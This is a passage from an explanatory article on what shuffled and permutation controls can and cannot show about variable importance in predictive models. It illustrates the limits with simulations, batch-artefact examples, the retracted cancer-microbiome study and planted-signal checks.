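| $X_1$ and $X_2$ are identical, the outcome equals both, and the model averages them | Either one | Conditionally | Marginally and functionally |
| $Y = X_1^2$, $X_2 = X_1^2$, and the analyst allows only linear models | $X_2$ | Conditionally | Predictively |
| $X$ affects $M$, and $M$ determines the outcome | $X$ | Conditionally | Causally |
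| A hidden cause affects both $X$ and the outcome | $X$ | Causally | Marginally, conditionally and predictively |
| $X$ changes only the spread of the outcome, and the loss is squared error | $X$ | Predictively | Conditionally |

In the second case, $X_1$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so it has no linear relationship with its square. Without $X_2$, a linear model can only predict the average, and its squared error rises from 0 to 0.089. A more flexible model could compute the square from $X_1$, and $X_2$ would then be predictively irrelevant too.

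(Another of their counterexamples doesn't work. It sets $Y = X_1$ and says that a second covariate matters once $X_1$ is known, but $X_1$ already determines the outcome. The two coins in the first section make the intended point.)

Raskutti and colleagues simulated six covariates arranged in ways like these, along with twelve columns of independent noise. In the version with a hidden cause, all six covariates were causally irrelevant. A method could score all six above every noise column, and an investigator who took those scores as evidence of causation would be wrong about all six.

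In another version, three covariates affected the outcome, and each had a highly correlated proxy that added no further information about it. Ordinary correlation gave the proxies high importance, while knockoffs gave them almost none. The noise columns couldn't have shown which method was right, because they were unrelated to the outcome both on their own and given the other covariates.

The choice of method also matters with real data. Raskutti and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish two types of breast tumour from 300 molecular measurements in 461 samples. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to a covariate along a path from a baseline input, gave the protein beta-catenin a high score, and the predicted probability changed sharply with the protein's level. Knockoffs did not detect that beta-catenin added anything to the other measurements. They gave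 a high score to one of the microRNAs (short RNA molecules that regulate genes), although the forest's average prediction hardly changed with that microRNA's level.

### How an artefact passes

Suppose a study has 200 people with cancer and 200 without. One laboratory processed the samples of 160 people with cancer and 40 without, and a second processed the rest. The table has three columns: the activity of a gene with a modest but real link to the disease, a reagent number that identifies the laboratory, and a treatment code that a clerk entered after the diagnosis. Each column's score is 400 times its squared correlation with the outcome.

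| Column | Correlation with cancer | Score | Average score of a permuted copy | Likely p-value with 99 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | 0.30 | 36 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Reagent number | 0.60 | 144 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Treatment code | 0.95 | 361 | 1 | 0.01 |

All three columns pass, the two artefacts by the widest margins, and more shuffles would only make the p-values smaller. Shuffling the reagent number breaks its link with cancer just as it would break a biological link, so the shuffled copy scores like noise and the original looks important.

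A model that used only the reagent number would classify 80% of these people correctly. At a third laboratory that uses the same reagent for everyone and tests equal numbers of people with and without cancer, it would classify 50% correctly. The treatment code would be blank for anyone still waiting for a diagnosis.

If the analyst shuffles the raw columns before preparing the data, the control can detect leaks like the postcode averages in the earlier section on comparing fits, but not the treatment code, which was already a leak in the raw table.

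A model can also learn a real effect other than the one the investigator is studying. Raskutti and colleagues discuss models that predict how a cell responds when researchers suppress one of its genes. The intervention disturbs the cell whichever gene it targets, so a model can look accurate by learning only this general response. Shuffling the gene labels across all cells, including untreated ones, would make that model less accurate, and so make it seem that it used information about individual genes. Shuffling the labels only among treated cells would be a better test.

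A covariate can also pass the control because it is a proxy for something else. A postcode may help to predict whether people repay loans partly because it indicates their ethnic group. It would have higher measured importance than its permuted copies, but a lender may consider it an unacceptable input. To find out whether the postcode reveals ethnic group, the analyst has to test whether it helps to predict ethnic group after accounting for the other covariates.

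Researchers sometimes overstate what a shuffled control shows. Kaushik and Re (2026), in *Computational mapping of resistance-relevant signals in proteins*, trained models to recognise proteins that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. With shuffled labels, performance fell to an AUC of 0.492, about the level of guessing. They present the shuffle as a way to exclude dataset artefacts and information leakage.

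A passed control can't rule out artefacts from the way the dataset was built. Kaushik and Re took the resistance proteins from three specialist databases and the other proteins from a general one, so a model might partly learn to tell the databases apart. They also excluded any protein from the general database that closely resembled a known resistance protein, which probably made the task easier. Shuffling the labels would hide both problems, so the control could not have detected an artefact, though their models may not rely on one.

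They also scrambled parts of each protein's sequence while preserving its length and composition. AUC fell to between 0.57 and 0.65, which is better evidence that the models used the order of the amino acids. But the models had been trained on intact proteins, so part of the fall could have come from the unfamiliar inputs. The random forest, for example, put almost every scrambled protein in the same class.

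### The dispute over cancer microbes

Poore, Kopylova and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2020 that traces of microbial DNA and RNA could identify a patient's type of cancer. They used 17,625 samples covering 33 cancer types, and most of their models were between 95% and 100% accurate. The journal retracted the paper in June 2024.

In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) identified two main errors. One was that the analysis had counted millions of human DNA fragments as bacterial. The other involved normalisation, a step meant to remove differences between batches of samples.

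One of the top covariates was a virus called *Hepandensovirus*. In the raw data, 17,624 samples had no trace of it and one had two fragments. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of an adrenal cancer had the same value, and only 77 samples of other kinds had a value that low. A model could therefore use the normalised value to recognise this cancer, even though no patient with the cancer had the virus.

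Gihawi and colleagues then took the normalised values for a part of the raw table in which every count was zero, covering 66 microbes in 12,803 tumours. Models trained on these values had a median sensitivity of 0.94 and a median specificity of 0.90 across 32 cancer types. For 14 of the types, they did at least as well as the published models.

The original team replied in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They ran two kinds of shuffled control, one with scrambled labels and one with shuffled microbe counts, on both the raw and the normalised data. Performance fell by similar amounts on the two datasets. They took this as strong evidence that normalisation had not biased the results.

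The shuffles apparently came after normalisation, though, and in that case they can't show whether the model used a viral signal or an artefact of normalisation. If a value of 3.0789 marks adrenal cancer, shuffling either the values or the labels separates that value from the cancer, so performance falls whether the value came from a virus or from the normalisation step.

A better control would shuffle the raw counts and then normalise them again, leaving each sample's cancer type, hospital and sequencing centre in place. Sepich-Poore and colleagues say the normalisation step was not given the cancer types. But they concede that the hospitals and centres had different mixes of cancers, so correcting for hospital and centre could in theory have introduced information about cancer type. If it did, normalising the shuffled counts would introduce the same information, and the models would still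 be accurate. Shuffling only the cancer labels, even before normalisation, would miss this problem because the labels would no longer match the hospitals.

Sepich-Poore and colleagues also had better evidence. When they trained separate models within each of seven sequencing centres, the raw and normalised data gave equivalent performance and similar lists of important microbes. They could still distinguish cancer types after removing more human DNA and using a cleaned database.

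This makes it unlikely that normalisation explains everything. It doesn't rule out other artefacts, such as differences between hospitals that sent samples to the same centre. The shuffled controls wouldn't detect those either.

### Relevant covariates that look like noise

Conversely, a covariate that scores like its permuted copies may still be relevant, because a weak effect is easy to miss in a small table. With 400 rows and a true correlation of 0.1, a covariate has about a 52% chance of exceeding the 5% cutoff from its own copies. The chance falls to 15% if the cutoff is based on the largest score among 20 columns, and to 2% with 1,000 columns.

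Redundant covariates can all fail the control. Suppose a forest divides the score of 101 from the three-covariate calculation equally among 50 near-identical versions of $X_1$. Each version scores about 2, while the best of 50 permuted columns typically scores about 6. Dropping all 50 versions would lose all the signal from $X_1$. Scoring them as a group and shuffling them together would avoid this.

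The breast tumour data provide an extreme case. Raskutti and colleagues used MinShap, which measures the smallest amount a covariate adds to any possible set of the others. All 300 measurements scored zero, although the random forest had a cross-validated AUC of 0.77. Most measurements had close substitutes, and the median of their highest correlations with any other measurement was 0.72.

Covariates that matter only in combination can be hard for a model to find. Suppose a tree has 20 yes/no columns, and the outcome depends only on whether two of them differ. Neither column is useful for the first split, so the tree picks one of them only 10% of the time. Once it has split on one, the other predicts the outcome perfectly. Adding 20 permuted copies halves the chance of first splitting on either column to 5%, so fitting the real and permuted columns together makes the interaction harder to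 find.

In the simulations where covariates mattered only in pairs, correlation, MinShap and LOCO all failed. LOCO should have worked, because removing either member of a pair makes the other useless. Raskutti and colleagues attribute its failure to boosted trees that had not learned the interactions accurately enough.

### Faults of the model and faults of the explanation

A surprising importance score may come from a flaw in the model or an error in the explanation method. For permuted columns in a combined fit, the analyst can tell which by changing the columns' values and checking whether the predictions change. If the predictions never change, the model ignores the columns, and any importance they receive is an error in the explanation method. If the predictions do change, the model has fitted noise, and the explanation method is correct to assign the columns some importance. Changing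 a permuted column doesn't create implausible cases, because the column has no real relationship with the others.

Low scores can be misleading as well. Raskutti and colleagues compared explanations of how a neural network classified ten images of handwritten digits. For the images it classified most confidently, the gradients were almost zero, so a gradient-based map was nearly blank. The network was still using the pixels, but its output was so close to the maximum that small changes to them barely affected it. Integrated gradients avoided this problem.

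Averaging can similarly hide an effect. Partial dependence plots show a model's average prediction at each value of one covariate. If a model predicts $x_1x_2$, and the two covariates are independent and each average zero, both plots are flat even though the predictions depend only on these covariates.

Researchers have also used randomisation to test explanation methods. According to Raskutti and colleagues, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) showed that some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image can be insensitive to the model or labels they are meant to explain. One test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, and another trains a model on shuffled labels. If the highlighted areas barely change, they can't be good evidence of what the original model learned. The later P-NET study found much the same problem in a biological network,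 where node scores were similar under real and shuffled labels.

Passing such a test proves little, because a method that returned new random numbers for every model would also pass. A method can also fail without being wrong. For example, if every image has a blank border, models trained on real and shuffled labels will both have to rely on the centre.

Finkelstein, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020), in *Look at the Loss*, give an example where the model was at fault. They simulated DNA sequences containing two short patterns, called motifs, that proteins bind to. In one dataset, the two motifs contributed independently to the strength of binding. In the other, they strengthened each other's effect. Finkelstein and colleagues trained 45 neural networks on each dataset and estimated the interaction by removing one motif, the other, or both:

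$$I = [f(\text{both}) - f(\text{neither})] - [f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{neither})] - [f(\text{second only}) - f(\text{neither})].$$

The null baseline was the same calculation repeated on shuffled sequences. All 45 networks trained on data without an interaction had interaction scores significantly above this baseline. The shuffle had destroyed the motifs themselves, and the false interactions tended to be largest where the motifs' separate effects were large. The baseline was therefore too low, for much the same reason that a shuffled batch marker is too weak a control for the real marker.

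The scores correctly described what the networks had learned, but the networks had learned false interactions. Networks with larger false interactions also tended to make larger prediction errors. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore subtracted the interaction from each prediction and checked whether the error on new sequences increased. A test that compared errors sequence by sequence detected the real interaction in all 45 networks. In the data without an interaction, it correctly found no benefit from including one in 44 of 45 networks with one common design and 26 of 45 with another. A less sensitive test, which did not pair the errors by sequence, classified every network correctly but might do less well with a weaker interaction.

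### Checks that fill the gaps

Finkelstein and colleagues knew the right answer because they had planted the signal. An analyst can also plant a signal in real data by adding a small multiple of a permuted column to a numerical outcome, then retrain the model and check whether that column now scores above the baseline. Repeating this with different multiples shows how strong an effect has to be for the procedure to usually detect it.

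In the three-covariate example, a covariate planted with a coefficient of 0.14 would score above the 5% cutoff about 80% of the time. If a real covariate with similar properties scores like noise, the analyst can say that an effect larger than 0.14 is unlikely, which is more useful than calling the covariate irrelevant. Planting an effect that depends on two columns, or giving the planted column several near-duplicates, would test for the other kinds of missed covariate.

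Planted signals can also test the measurements. In *Pan-cancer analyses reveal cancer-type-specific fungal ecologies and bacteriome interactions*, Narunsky-Haziza, Sepich-Poore and colleagues (2022) mixed DNA from 17 fungi and added a tiny amount to human DNA. Their procedure detected 14 of the 17, and 99.89% of the sequence fragments belonged to species in the mixture. This shows that the procedure could detect fungi at low levels, but not that fungi differ between cancers.

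Data from another site or period are a good test for an artefact, provided they don't contain it too. Kaushik and Re tested their models on 527 additional proteins, but the proteins without resistance came from the same general database as before, so a model that classified proteins by their source database could have passed again.

It also matters whether the analyst retrains the model. Narunsky-Haziza and colleagues chose 20 fungi that distinguished people with cancer from healthy people in one set of blood samples. They then trained new models on those fungi in a second set, with average AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. This supports the choice of fungi, but a retrained model can learn whatever artefacts the new samples contain. Applying the original model unchanged would be a stricter test. If that model failed, the analyst would still need to find out why, because a genuine relationship can also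 differ between populations.

Removing suspected artefacts works only if the analyst knows which features to suspect. Narunsky-Haziza and colleagues processed 295 blank samples alongside their tissue samples, which led them to discard 34 of 456 fungal species as likely contamination. Many older datasets have no blanks. Sepich-Poore and colleagues instead searched their database for microbial genomes that contained human DNA and removed all 145 affected groups of microbes. Their models performed about as well without those groups, which suggests that the models did not depend on the contamination this search could find.

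The analyst can also train a model on the suspected artefact alone, such as the laboratory or hospital. If that model predicts the outcome well, the main model could be using the same information, and the analyst should check whether the main model still predicts well within each laboratory or hospital. Removing columns can change a model's accuracy even when those columns are noise, so replacing them with uninformative substitutes is better.

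An experiment is the most direct check on a causal claim. Raskutti and colleagues prove that marginal and causal irrelevance coincide if the investigator assigns the covariate's values at random. Without random assignment, the investigator needs other assumptions about what causes what, and shuffling the covariate cannot supply them.

| Claim | Control it needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
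| The model gives little weight to noise | Permuted and combined fits, scored on held-out rows | Permuted columns have a large total score, or changing them noticeably changes the predictions |
| The covariates as a set are related to the outcome | Outcome or whole-row shuffles that respect any groups or time order | The real fit predicts held-out outcomes no better than the shuffled fits |
| A particular covariate is associated with the outcome | A separate score for that covariate, compared with its permuted copies | It scores no higher than the copies, in a table large enough to detect the effect |
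| A covariate adds information to the others | Knockoffs or another conditional test | A replacement that keeps its links with the other covariates does just as well |
| The model does not depend on a leak or batch marker | Shuffles before data preparation, tests within batches, and the unchanged model on new data | Blank or shuffled inputs still predict the outcome, or accuracy collapses within batches or at a new site |
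| A covariate affects the outcome | A randomised experiment, or a causal analysis with stated assumptions | Changing the covariate leaves the outcome unchanged |
| A low-scoring covariate has no important effect | Planted signals of known strength, including interactions and near-duplicates | Planted effects large enough to matter also score low |
| The scores describe what the model learned | Direct changes to the inputs, and randomised weights or labels | Columns that never affect predictions score high, or the scores stay the same when the model's behaviour changes |
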